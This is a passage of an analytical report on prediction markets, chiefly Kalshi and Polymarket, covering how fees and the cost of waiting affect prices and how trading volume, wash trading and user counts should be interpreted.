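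*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) derives a band of this kind from a model in which traders follow the Kelly rule and their beliefs are spread evenly around the true probability. Without fees, the price in the model equals the true probability. With fees, the traders with the most accurate beliefs stay out because their estimates are closest to the price. The remaining traders are wrong in both directions, so their errors roughly cancel. If the errors leaned one way, the price would move until the accurate traders' estimates fell outside the band, which would give them a reason to trade.

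Fees also reduce the profit from researching a question, and this may matter more. A trader who has worked out that a 50-cent contract has a 53% chance of paying out expects to make 3 cents before Kalshi's fee and 1.25 cents after it. On an obscure question, that difference could determine whether anyone does the research.

### Why the fee follows the variance

P × (1 − P) is the variance of the contract's payoff if the price P equals the true probability. The payoff is $1 with probability P and nothing otherwise, so its average squared distance from the mean is P × (1 − P)² + (1 − P) × P², which simplifies to P × (1 − P). The fee is therefore proportional to the bet's uncertainty, as measured by variance.

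Ignoring rounding, a Kalshi taker has to think the odds are wrong by about 7% to expect a profit, whatever the price. At 50 cents, a buyer needs to believe the probability is above 51.75%, which means odds of 1.07 to 1 rather than 1 to 1. At 1 cent, the fee is 0.07 cents, so the buyer's threshold is 1.07%, which again raises the odds by 7%. With a flat fee of 1 cent, a buyer would need to think the odds were 4% too low at 50 cents, but at 1 cent they would need to think the event was at least twice as likely as the price implied.

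In Whelan's model, flat fees also move prices away from the true probabilities, because traders buy less of a riskier bet. A flat 1-cent fee raises the cost of a 10-cent long shot to 11 cents and the variance of the bet from 0.090 to 0.098. For a trader buying the favourite, the cost rises from 90 to 91 cents, but the variance falls to 0.082. Demand for the long shot therefore shrinks more than demand for the favourite, and the long shot's price drops. In Whelan's simulation, the cheapest contracts were priced about 15% below their true probability with the flat fee and about 3% below it with Kalshi's formula.

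Kalshi's fee formula takes the largest share of the stake at low prices, up to nearly 7%, so buyers of long shots lose the most per dollar even when every price is right. Nobody in the model misjudges small chances, but after fees its returns resemble those produced by the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of unlikely outcomes to be overpriced and likely ones underpriced.

Fees can't fully explain the bias in real markets. In the model, long shots are slightly too cheap before fees, but *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that low-priced contracts on Kalshi win far less often than buyers need to break even after fees. The bias also appears where trading is free. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculated returns before fees on contracts bought below 10 cents on Polymarket's international exchange, up to March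 2026. With every market weighted equally, buyers lost 5.2% in markets without fees and 13.0% in markets with them. Weighting every dollar equally instead gives a 20.8% loss without fees and a 10.0% gain with them, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Polymarket had so far charged fees mainly on crypto and some sports, so the comparison also partly reflects differences between subjects.

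### What waiting costs

Traders pay for a contract now and collect at settlement. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere and puts the chance of an event at 95% will pay at most 0.95 / 1.04, or about 91 cents, for a contract that settles in a year. Kalshi's fee would lower that by about another half cent.

A trader on the other side does not close the gap. To a trader who believes Yes has a 95% chance, the No contract is worth 5 cents in a year and 4.8 cents today, so buying No makes sense only if Yes costs more than 95.2 cents. Between 91.3 and 95.2 cents, that trader has no reason to trade. This range is about 3.8 cents wide, which is the cost of locking up a dollar for a year, because each pair of Yes and No tokens has exactly $1 of collateral behind it, as Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains for the international exchange.

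At a belief of 50%, the gap has the same width but is centred on the belief, running from 48.1 to 51.9 cents. Nearly all of it lies below the true probability at 95% and above it at 5%, so waiting costs pull long-range prices towards the middle. For a contract that settles in a month, the gap is only a third of a cent. In early December 2026, almost two years before the 2028 presidential election, a trader who is 95% confident of some result should pay no more than about 88 cents if the stake earns no interest.

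*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded around 96 cents. Few traders can have thought the chance of his return was 4%, but buying No meant locking up money for most of the year to earn 4.2%.

The paper estimates the return that traders demand for waiting from the highest prices, at each length of time before settlement, of Polymarket contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least seven days. The implied annual return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on how strictly the paper defined "highest". In a sample of 4,273 markets, the shortfall of prices against outcomes grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement. Adjusting for the cost of waiting removed between 48% and 88% of that growth.

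The upper end of that range is probably too high. Some of those contracts were still slightly uncertain, and the calculation counts that uncertainty as a cost of waiting. The study also left out markets that later reversed sharply. Excluding favourites that collapsed makes the remaining ones look underpriced, especially at prices quoted long before settlement, which had more time to collapse.

The cost of waiting also cannot explain pricing errors close to settlement. Le estimates that a political contract trading at 70 cents on Kalshi a week before it resolves has about an 83% chance of paying out. A week's interest on 83 cents is less than a tenth of a cent, and the fee is 1.5 cents, so something else must account for more than 11 points of the 13-point gap.

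### Interest and holding rewards

An exchange can offset the cost of waiting by paying interest. In early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions, down from the 4.05% it announced when it introduced the scheme. It revalues positions at midnight Eastern time, at the last traded price, and pays the interest monthly. Only customers in the United States and its territories qualify, and they need an average monthly balance of at least $250.

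For those customers, interest removes most of the distortion. If they could earn 4% elsewhere, the net cost of waiting falls to about half a percent a year, and the trader who thinks the probability is 95% can pay about 94.5 cents for the one-year contract instead of 91. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so nobody buying a 2028 contract knows how much interest they will earn on it.

Polymarket's international exchange pays a 4.00% annual holding reward in selected markets only, with the stated aim "to keep long-term pricing accurate". It samples the value of each customer's eligible positions at a random moment every hour, pays daily from its own treasury, and can change the rate or cap the total. Its published list has 13 events, including control of Congress after the 2026 midterms and whether several national leaders would leave office before 2027. By December 2026, only the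 four events on the list about the 2028 presidential election had more than a month left to run. Buyers of other long-range contracts bear the full cost of waiting. The Polymarket US incentives described in the previous section reward trading and standing orders, not holding a position.

The 4% reward counts Yes and No shares alike, so someone who holds equal numbers of both in an eligible market collects it without taking a view on the event. Gebele and Matthes point out that traders who can earn this may demand a higher return before they buy near-certain contracts that carry no reward. The researchers did not see this effect clearly in the data, nor did they see an obvious break in prices when the reward began.

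They did find that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most points before settlement. Interest would produce that difference, but the exchanges' different customers, fees and questions could also explain it.

Better evidence comes from some Polymarket events with several candidates, where traders can exchange No contracts on different candidates for cash and Yes contracts on the rest. In a three-way race, No on A and No on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 plus a Yes on C. The exchange releases the dollar immediately. Near-certain contracts in these events traded closer to $1 than ordinary ones, and more so when there were more candidates, as the theory predicts. Long-range election prices are therefore less distorted in these events than in plain Yes-or-No markets.

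### The case for and against free trading

Free trading removes the fee from the band and lets traders keep the full reward for correcting an error. It also removes the cost of some unhelpful trading, such as people trading with themselves to inflate volume or earn rewards.

Makers also lose money to faster traders, a problem in the 15-minute crypto markets where Polymarket first charged fees. If Bitcoin jumps and the chance that it will finish higher goes from 50% to 53%, fast software that buys makers' outdated offers at 50 cents gains 3 cents per contract at their expense. Finance Magnates reported that at least one wallet made thousands of such trades in a month, almost always successfully, by selling moments later when the prices had converged. Makers can protect themselves only by widening their spreads or offering fewer contracts, which costs slower customers money too.

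From January, buying at about 50 cents and selling again cost roughly 1.56 cents per contract in fees by Polymarket's published table, or 3.15 cents by Finance Magnates' figure. The lower charge would take about half of the 3-cent gain in this example, and the higher one all of it. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026), in *Polymarket Bets on Degens*, disputed that Polymarket wanted to drive the bots out. They argued that bots are useful because they close price gaps and add volume, and that the fee was more likely meant to pay makers and attract short-term crypto traders. Deterring bots and paying makers are compatible, since makers who lose less to bots and also receive the fees can quote narrower spreads.

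*OpenMarket* (2026) describes an attempt to profit from these markets by comparing their prices with Bitcoin prices on Binance, a large crypto exchange. No version of the strategy made a profit after fees and the spread, though the spread was usually the smallest possible. The best published model also forecast slightly worse than Polymarket's own order book. All the data came from February to May 2026, after the fee began, so the strategy might have failed even without it.

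Someone who reads prices as forecasts gains little from having a Bitcoin market corrected a second sooner. The case for fees is therefore strongest in very fast markets and weakest in slow ones with few traders. Polymarket's November 2026 rates only partly follow this reasoning. Traders pay more in the fastest Bitcoin markets than in economics and weather markets, but they also pay the higher rate in election markets.

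### Before and after the fees of 2026

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of the fees. It uses the blockchain record of trades on the international exchange up to 28 April 2026. Because Polymarket introduced fees in different categories in different months, the paper could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares how markets changed when their fees began with how other markets changed over the same period.

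After the fees, spreads widened by 0.8 cents on one estimate and 0.7 cents on another. Both estimates are based on trades because the blockchain doesn't record quotes. The share of trading that looked circular, a rough sign of fake trades, fell by 0.04 percentage points. Buying and selling became more one-sided, which Qin and Yang interpret as casual traders leaving and better-informed ones staying. Makers who face better-informed takers would widen their spreads.

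The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The median spread across the exchange rose only from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 cents in 2026, measured by the same method that gave the 0.8-cent effect. The paper calls some of its own significance statistics implausibly large and says that the one-sidedness of trading was already changing before the fees.

The study also assigns the fees on politics and most other subjects to March, but Polymarket introduced them on 30 March, so nearly all of that month was free. It assigns the crypto fees to January, when Polymarket charged them only on 15-minute markets, which the main estimates exclude. It groups geopolitics, which never had a fee, with politics. Towards the end of the period, traders were also moving to Polymarket's new contracts, which could have widened spreads on the old ones even without a fee.

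Trading volume is also hard to interpret. pineanalytics put daily sports volume at $100–150 million before the February fees and $150–250 million after them, but the later period included the American college basketball tournament, which Polymarket was subsidising through maker rewards. Daily crypto volume reached $100–120 million around the time fees widened in early March, then settled at $73–100 million, which pineanalytics considered normal variation.

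None of these studies isolates the effect of the fees or compares accuracy before and after them. Qin and Yang tested accuracy across 1,019 markets and found smaller forecasting errors where spreads were wider. They attribute this to specialists trading in niche markets, so the finding is not evidence that higher costs improve forecasts.

The fee change of 20 November 2026 offers a better test. Polymarket's international exchange cut its rate on economics and weather from 0.05 to 0.01, while Polymarket US kept 0.05. A researcher could compare quoted spreads, the number of contracts on offer and the money staked before and after that date, using questions that both exchanges list on the same terms. Polymarket also changed its maker rebates that day, which makes the effect of the fee cut harder to isolate. Election markets had the same change in rebates but a slightly higher fee, so they could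 help to separate the two effects.

Accuracy would be much harder to test. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is q and the price is P, the expected score is q × (1 − q) + (P − q)². On an even-chance question, a price at the edge of Kalshi's band therefore adds 0.0175², or 0.0003, to a score of 0.25. Detecting that difference would take about 13,000 independent questions, even if every price sat at the edge and a researcher could see what each price would have been without the fee. A study of ordinary size would find an effect on accuracy only if fees changed who trades or how much work traders put into their estimates.

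## What trading volume counts

Most published trading volume counts each contract at its face value, the $1 it could pay, so a contract bought for 1 cent adds as much to the total as one bought for 99 cents. Kalshi's volume for October 2026, about $98 billion and far more than any other exchange's, is counted this way. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports data from the venture firm a16z crypto for all prediction markets together. October's volume was $123.6 billion at face value, and buyers paid $22.7 billion for those contracts. The difference matters because people often take heavy trading as a sign that many well-informed people stand behind a price.

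### The monthly record since 2024

The Block, a news and data company that covers digital assets, measures volume on both Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange by counting contracts at face value and including only the taker's side of each trade. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from The Block's data as published in Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Polymarket's column is the combined total minus Kalshi's volume.

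| Month | Kalshi | Polymarket international |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| August 2024 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| September 2024 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| October 2024 | 0.28 | 4.27 |
| November 2024 | 1.27 | 3.47 |
| December 2024 | 0.23 | 3.25 |
| January 2025 | 0.17 | 2.65 |
| February 2025 | 0.19 | 1.53 |
| March 2025 | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| April 2025 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| May 2025 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| June 2025 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
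| July 2025 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| August 2025 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| September 2025 | 2.86 | 1.65 |
| October 2025 | 4.40 | 4.10 |
| November 2025 | 5.81 | 4.33 |
| December 2025 | 6.58 | 5.31 |
| January 2026 | 9.55 | 7.66 |
| February 2026 | 10.44 | 7.94 |
| March 2026 | 13.00 | 10.57 |
| April 2026 | 14.81 | 9.01 |

At the start of 2024, the major exchanges together traded less than $100 million a month, according to Dune's *Prediction Markets*. The presidential election raised Polymarket's volume first, and in October 2024 its exchange traded 15 times as much as Kalshi. Kalshi had almost no sports trading until 2025, but sports then supplied most of its growth. When the football season began in September 2025, Kalshi's sports volume rose from $0.66 billion to $2.56 billion in a month, and Kalshi overtook Polymarket's exchange. Polymarket's exchange still traded more over all of 2025, $27.1 billion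 against Kalshi's $24.1 billion.

For the months since April 2026, the figures come from several trackers:

- **Kalshi:** Asplund, in *Kalshi at $3.5B/year*, estimated about $30 billion for June. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, gave about $142 billion for the third quarter. The October figure, $98.2 billion, is from DeFi Rate's *Volume Report*.
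- **Polymarket US:** The Block counted $1.3 billion in April, according to Pew Research Center. TickerTracker, which also uses face value, counted $4.04 billion in June and $14.77 billion in October, as EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) reports.

Kalshi, Polymarket US and Polymarket's international exchange together traded $19.46 billion in the week of 21–27 September, and Kalshi accounted for 80.5% of it, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). DeFi Rate's figures for the following week imply that Polymarket US traded about $2.84 billion of that total. That leaves just under $1 billion, or 5%, for the international exchange. At that pace it would trade about $4 billion a month, less than half of what The Block recorded in April.

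The change of tracker may explain some of that fall. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* lists $2.17 billion for December 2025, far below The Block's $5.31 billion, but $12.22 billion for March 2026, above The Block's $10.57 billion. A single difference in method wouldn't reverse the gap, so it's unwise to join the two series.

The trackers agree more closely on Kalshi, and both report $14.81 billion for April. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* describes Kalshi's volume as counting both sides of every trade, but its total appears to count only one. The Block counts one side, and a total that counted both would be about twice as high.

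Market shares also depend on which exchanges the tracker includes. In September, DeFi Rate put Kalshi's share of combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange at a record 92.0%. The 80.5% share for a week in late September is lower because it also counts trading on Polymarket US. Without Polymarket US, Kalshi's share that week would have been about 94%.

### Face value and stake

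Volume counted at face value can far exceed the money people bet. On Saturday 19 September 2026, Kalshi had its first $3 billion day, with volume of $3.01 billion. Long-shot combos made up 38% of that, or about $1.14 billion, but their buyers had staked only $4.1 million, as Tupikova reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (2026). They staked 0.36 cents per dollar of volume. If they had spent the same $4.1 million on contracts at 50 cents, they would have added only $8.2 million to Kalshi's volume.

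Without those bets, the day's volume would have been more than a third lower. Kalshi's $18.2 million in fees would hardly have changed, though, because the taker fee before rounding is at most 7% of the stake.

Combining ordinary bets is enough to produce such low prices. If eleven independent outcomes each have a 60% chance, all eleven will happen 0.36% of the time. Ramsey and Gouker (2026) report in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* that combos of 11 or more outcomes made up 47% of Kalshi's combo volume on the weekend before the record.

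When a trade creates new contracts, face value approximates the money that both sides tie up, because the Yes buyer and the No buyer together put up $1 per contract. In a long-shot combo, the maker supplies more than 99 cents of that dollar. Face value overstates the money tied up when an existing contract passes from one holder to another, because nobody has to put up a new dollar.

For most purposes, though, the money buyers paid is a better measure than face value of how much people are betting. According to a16z crypto's figures, money paid rose 25% from September to October 2026, while face value rose 58%. The average price of a contract therefore fell from about 23 cents to 18 cents, as would be expected if combos made up a growing share of trading.

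Comparisons with sportsbooks often mix face value with stakes. Pew Research Center compared the $24 billion traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026, which is the face value of the contracts, with the roughly $14 billion a month that Americans staked at legal sportsbooks in 2025. Comparing only stakes would still be imperfect, because someone who buys a contract and sells it before the game adds to the exchange's volume twice.

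Measuring volume by the money staked also changes how the exchanges compare. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers of Polymarket's international exchange had traded 29.0 billion contracts worth $15.5 billion up to October 2025, an average of 53 cents each. Kalshi's combos are far cheaper. El Safy calculated in the newsletter *Predicted* that buyers paid $1.42 billion for combos with a face value of $14.0 billion between September 2025 and June 2026, or about 10 cents for each $1 contract.

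DeFi Rate put the international exchange's "dollar volume" at $519 million for the week from 28 September to 4 October. It defines the term elsewhere as contracts times the price paid. Buyers across all exchanges paid an average of $5.1 billion a week in October. By the amount paid, the international exchange had perhaps a tenth of the market, two or three times its share by face value. The rest is harder to divide between Kalshi and Polymarket US because both sell so many cheap combos.

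### Without combos, and by open positions

Combos grew to almost half of Kalshi's volume in the year after their launch in September 2025. By June 2026 they made up 26.8% of its weekly volume, by El Safy's count. In the third quarter they accounted for about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion, according to Gouker. On the weekend of 12–13 September they reached 61% of volume.

Polymarket US depends on combos at least as much. They accounted for nearly all of its growth in late September, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026), and more than 70% of its volume on one Sunday in November, according to EconoTimes.

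Those shares allow a rough comparison of October volume without combos. If combos made up 48% to 61% of Kalshi's volume, its other contracts came to $38 billion to $51 billion. If they made up 70% of Polymarket US's volume, its other contracts came to about $4.4 billion. Kalshi's lead over Polymarket US would then grow from about 7 to 1 to between 9 and 12 to 1. The true lead would be smaller if the 70%, which is from a football Sunday, is too high for the whole month, as it probably is. Kalshi's lead over the international exchange would shrink by about half, since average prices there are near 50 cents and long-shot combos can therefore make up little of its volume.

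Combo volume is also weak evidence of forecast quality. Makers can work out a combo's price largely from the prices of its components, and few people need to know the chance that eleven particular teams and players will all succeed. Counting trades instead of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because many trades are tiny. In El Safy's data, combos priced at 2 cents or less made up 20% of combo trades but 4.6% of the money.

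Open interest is the face value of contracts people still hold. Holloway and Hackett's *Charts* puts it at $1.48 billion for the whole industry in the week ending 15 June 2026. By October it was $3.1 billion, about a fortieth of that month's volume. Most combos on a Saturday's games settle by Sunday, so they add a lot to volume but only briefly to open interest.

The two companies were close in open interest in the spring of 2026. Datawallet's *Prediction Market Statistics & Trends in 2026* lists $487 million for Kalshi and $422 million for Polymarket, a lead of 15%. In monthly volume, Kalshi led Polymarket's international exchange by 23% in March and 64% in April. Datawallet is a secondary source, and its figures predate the rapid growth in combos, so they can't show how the companies compare now. Open interest also rises sharply near big events. On the day of the Super Bowl in February,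 combos accounted for $137.9 million, or 16.5%, of Kalshi's open interest, which implies a total of about $836 million.

### Perpetual futures

A perpetual future is a contract with no settlement date whose value follows a price, such as Bitcoin's. Its payoff doesn't depend on whether an event happens, so its price isn't a probability. Perpetual futures can also produce large volumes from small deposits. If an exchange lets a customer open a $10,000 position with a $1,000 deposit, the trade usually counts as $10,000 of volume.

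Kalshi launched perpetual futures on cryptocurrencies in 2026 and charged no fees on them. Asplund put their volume at about $7 billion a month. Kalshi's estimated June volume of $30 billion appears to include these futures, because Asplund says they helped push the exchange past $1 billion a day. If so, event contracts would account for about $23 billion.

Kalshi told Fortune that institutions traded $26.3 billion of prediction-market contracts in October, excluding perpetual futures (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). That figure is directly comparable only with Kalshi totals that also exclude perpetual futures.

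### Trades counted twice

Adding up the blockchain records of Polymarket's international exchange counts each trade twice. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, found that each transaction produces one record for every maker and another for the taker, and that the taker's record covers the same trades as the makers' records. If someone sells Yes tokens for $4.13, a dashboard that adds up all the records shows $8.26 in volume.

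In a more complicated example, a taker sold 10,000 Yes tokens at 0.9 cents each and received $90. One maker bought 3,157 of them for $28.41. The exchange paired the other 6,843 with No tokens that another maker was selling, redeemed each pair for $1, and gave $61.59 to the taker and $6,781.39 to that maker.

This trade's size is $90 measured by the taker's cash, about $6,810 by the makers' cash, and $10,000 by face value. Slivkoff considers all three measures legitimate, and maker and taker cash totals are about the same over days or months. But adding every record counts the trade twice, giving 20,000 contracts and $6,900 in cash.

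Slivkoff says that most Polymarket dashboards made this mistake, and that DefiLlama, Allium and Blockworks were correcting theirs. A chart of money paid that shows about $2.5 billion for both October and November 2024 is probably still double-counting. Slivkoff works at Paradigm, an investment firm that owns part of Kalshi and so stood to benefit from a smaller figure for Polymarket, but anyone can check the argument against the blockchain. According to an article on the crypto exchange MEXC's site, a data analyst affiliated with Polymarket replied that the company's own site had always shown one-sided face value, as Kalshi does. The dispute was therefore about outside dashboards. The Block's series in the table above counts only one side.

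### Trades between linked wallets

One-sided counting doesn't remove wash trades, including those that partners arrange to inflate volume. Pseudonymous wallets and free trading made wash trades easy on Polymarket's international exchange until 2026. Many traders also expected Polymarket to issue its own token and give it away to active users, which gave them an incentive to appear active.

Sirolly and colleagues, at Columbia University and Barnard College, looked for wash trades in the exchange's full record from November 2022 to October 2025. They scored each wallet by how consistently it closed its positions. That score alone would also flag honest market makers and people taking profits, so they repeatedly replaced it with a weighted average of the wallet's initial score and the scores of the wallets it had traded with, until the scores settled. This lowers the score of a market maker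 who deals with ordinary customers but keeps it high for a wallet that trades mainly with others that consistently close their positions. The researchers classified trades between high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades.

Earlier methods mostly searched for closed loops, in which tokens return to where they started. They miss chains that an outsider breaks by accepting one of the orders. Sirolly and colleagues caught many trades in such chains.

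They classified nearly 25% of all volume as likely wash trading and flagged 14% of the exchange's 1.26 million wallets. The share of volume began to rise in July 2024, peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% in early October. The estimates are the same in the version that Fortune (2025) covered in November 2025 and the January 2026 version.

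The share also differed by subject. It was 45% in sports, 17% in elections, 12% in other politics and 3% in crypto. The weekly share in election markets peaked at 95% in March 2025.

No independent record shows which trades were fake, so the researchers could not measure their error rate directly. They found supporting evidence in direct money transfers between flagged wallets and in shared display names. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves.

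In the table, Polymarket's volume barely fell after the 2024 election, from $3.47 billion in November to $3.25 billion in December. But if more than half of December's volume was fake, real trading fell sharply. Wash trades could also mislead the site's users, because its home page ranked markets by volume over the past 24 hours.

The study ended before Polymarket introduced fees on most markets, but Qin and Yang's cruder measure of circular trading fell only slightly after the fees began. Kalshi's identity checks and taker fees are reasons to expect less wash trading there, but outsiders can't run the same test because Kalshi's public record doesn't identify accounts.

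### What people trade

The two companies' customers trade very different things. Pew Research Center gives these shares of face-value volume from July 2024 to April 2026:

| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket international |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics, including elections and geopolitics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else, including economics | 9% | 10% |

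Total volume over those 22 months was nearly equal, at about $74 billion on Kalshi and $76 billion on Polymarket's exchange. But political volume was roughly $24 billion on Polymarket and $3.3 billion on Kalshi. Even if 17% of Polymarket's political volume was fake, the rest would still be about six times Kalshi's. More than a third of Kalshi's political volume came in the month of the 2024 election.

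Kalshi's sports share of volume can change a lot depending on whether combos count as sports. In May 2026, Kalshi's general counsel put the share at 70%, a figure that The Event Horizon's *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?* disputed. El Safy's data suggest that the 70% figure leaves out combos. After combos launched, single sports contracts made up 70.3% of volume and combos another 16.6%. In a sample of 135,426 open combos from May, 99.89% of the components were sports bets. With combos included, the sports share was about 87%.

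Finance and economics together made up less than 1% of Kalshi's trading volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, while combos and sports made up about 85%, according to TickerTracker data that Chernikova cites. But if volume in those 30 days was close to October's, 1% would still be almost $1 billion, more than Kalshi traded in all subjects in August 2025.

Trading outside sports has grown quickly in absolute terms. a16z crypto's *Charts* put it at $3.6 billion in one week in summer 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket combined, up from about $200 million a week in July 2025. The increase is less impressive if that figure counts combos as non-sports trading.

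### Choosing a figure

The Block's series is the best of these for measuring growth over several years, as long as the reader discounts Polymarket's figures for late 2024 and early 2025. Money paid is better for comparing prediction markets with sportsbooks, or one exchange with another. Open interest is useful for studying long-range forecasts because it shows how much money is staked on events that haven't happened yet.

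You can't learn much about a particular forecast from any of these totals. In the first 20 days of October 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, people traded nearly $104 million of election contracts on four prediction markets, according to DeFi Rate. If that figure is face value, Kalshi's customers traded that much in total every 50 minutes, on average, that month. Much of October's increase came from two questions, the Texas Senate race and control of the House, so people traded far less on many other races.

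## How many people trade, and how they arrive

Trading volume doesn't show how many people's trades set a price, because one firm with fast software can trade more contracts in a day than thousands of casual bettors. A count of traders would help, but Kalshi and Polymarket define a user differently. Published figures for 2026 range from several hundred thousand wallets to tens of millions of web visits.

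### User counts since 2024

The analytics firm Apptopia estimates how many people download a phone app and how many open it each day. *Polymarket and Kalshi see massive drop in users* (Roberts, 2025) used these estimates to follow both companies after the 2024 election. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Downloads Zoom Past Gambling Apps Ahead of Super Bowl* (2026) gives a later download count.

Anyone can count the wallets that traded on Polymarket's international exchange. The monthly figures for 2025 come from The Block's *Polymarket activity rebounds to new highs while Kalshi dominates in volume*. MEXC reported a later count by the data firm Token Terminal, and The Defiant reported a quarterly count from a study by Bitget Wallet and Polymarket.

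AlienWP (2026) and Basis Desk estimate web visits, so someone who returns ten times counts as ten visits. The other figures are Kalshi's own. The company claimed 2 million monthly users in May 2026 and told CNBC that it had added 3 million users during the football World Cup (Tolomia, 2026, *Kalshi surged to 3 million new users*).

| Date | Kalshi | Polymarket | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
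| 6 November 2024 | about 400,000 | about 300,000 | people who opened the app that day | Roberts |
| November 2024 | about 7 million | 40 million | web visits in the month | AlienWP |
| January 2025 | – | 462,600 | traders active in the month, international exchange | The Block |
| Mid-June 2025 | 27,000–32,000 | 5,000–10,000 | people who opened the app each day | Roberts |
| August 2025 | – | 227,420 | traders active in the month, international exchange | The Block |
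| October 2025 | – | 477,850 | traders active in the month, international exchange | The Block |
| January 2026 | 3 million | – | app downloads in the month | Bloomberg |
| February 2026 | – | 679,000 | wallet addresses active in a month, international exchange | MEXC |
| January–March 2026 | – | 1.29 million | wallets active in the quarter, international exchange | The Defiant |
| March 2026 | 13 million | 45.3 million | web visits in the month | AlienWP |
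| May 2026 | 2 million | – | "monthly users" | Kalshi |
| June–July 2026 | 3 million | – | new users during the World Cup | Tolomia |
| October 2026 | 28 million | 38 million | web visits in the month | Basis Desk |

Polymarket US is the hardest of the three exchanges to measure, because its trades aren't on a public blockchain. *Kalshi Hits $1B on Winner Market* (Breen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from an Apptopia comparison of six apps (Kalshi, Polymarket and four sportsbooks). In June 2026, Kalshi had 38% of the six apps' combined daily users and Polymarket had 13%. A year earlier, the two together had about 6%, and the combined total was roughly a quarter the size.

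Those shares and the mid-June 2025 figures in the table imply roughly 0.8 to 1 million daily app users for Kalshi in June 2026 and about 300,000 for Polymarket. The calculation is crude because it multiplies several rounded estimates. Many of the 300,000 were probably customers of Polymarket US, which was available only through an iPhone app, but the comparison doesn't separate Polymarket's two exchanges.

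### Why the counts don't match

One trader can hold several wallets, so wallet counts probably overstate the number of people trading, though nobody knows by how much. In their study of wash trading, Sirolly and colleagues found large clusters of wallets that appeared to be linked.

Wallet counts also depend on the period they cover. The 1.29 million wallets active in the first quarter of 2026 include many that traded in only one of the three months, so the figure doesn't contradict Token Terminal's 679,000 a month. It is also slightly more than the 1.26 million wallets in the wash-trading study's entire record, which ended in October 2025, so activity has grown, though its exact level is uncertain. ForkLog's *Monthly Trading Volumes on Prediction Platforms Surpass $20 Billion* cites a count by the blockchain analysts TRM Labs of 840,000 wallets across several platforms in early 2026.

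Kalshi counts people who never trade as users. In August 2026, the company said that about three-quarters of its users had never deposited money and came to follow the prices, according to *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade* (Chepkova, 2026). If the same proportion held for Kalshi's 2 million monthly users in May, only about 500,000 of them had ever deposited money, which would be fewer than the number of wallets active in a month on Polymarket's international exchange. But the proportion may well be different among people who visit every month.

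Customers who trade through a broker cause the opposite error, an undercount. Someone who buys Kalshi contracts in Robinhood's app doesn't open Kalshi's app or visit its website, so app and web data leave them out, and Kalshi's own count may too. In 2025, when Robinhood supplied about half of Kalshi's volume, app and web data missed many of the people whose orders set Kalshi's prices.

Even figures from a single source need some care. Apptopia describes its figures as informed estimates. Kalshi told Roberts that the estimate of its user numbers was accurate but that it had about 13,000 downloads a day in June 2025. Both apps had their record day on 6 November 2024, the day after the election, partly because winners opened them to collect their money.

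### What brought people in

The 2024 presidential election brought the first large group of users. In October and November 2024, politics accounted for 90% of trading on Kalshi and 65% on Polymarket's international exchange, according to Pew Research Center. On some days that October, Apptopia recorded more than 100,000 US downloads of Kalshi's app and more than 50,000 of Polymarket's, although Polymarket's exchange was closed to Americans.

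Kalshi's next users came largely for sports. In October 2025, Kalshi announced that its user base had grown 20-fold in a year, but didn't say how large it was. It had very few users a year earlier because it had only just begun to offer election contracts. In January 2026, ahead of the Super Bowl, people downloaded Kalshi's app more than four times as often as either DraftKings' or FanDuel's.

The number of active traders on Polymarket's international exchange nearly doubled between September and October 2025. The football season had started, but the company had also hinted at launching a token, so part of the increase may reflect extra wallets rather than new people. The record web traffic of March 2026 was at least partly due to betting on the war with Iran, but Election Day 2024 remained the busiest single day on both companies' sites.

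The World Cup in June and July 2026 brought Kalshi more new users than any other event for which it has published a figure. Kalshi advertised heavily, and ChatGPT displayed its odds to people who searched for match information. Apptopia found that Kalshi and Polymarket accounted for 78.5% of June installs across six betting apps. Some of the newcomers were already bettors. The share of DraftKings users who also opened Kalshi rose from 12% on 1 June to 17.4% by 22 June, while the share of Kalshi users who opened DraftKings or FanDuel fell.

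The newcomers also made Kalshi's audience less like a sportsbook's. During the tournament, its weekly female users grew 106% and its male users 54%. Growth was fastest among people aged 46 and over. Women made up a third of its weekly users, compared with 22% to 23% at DraftKings and FanDuel.

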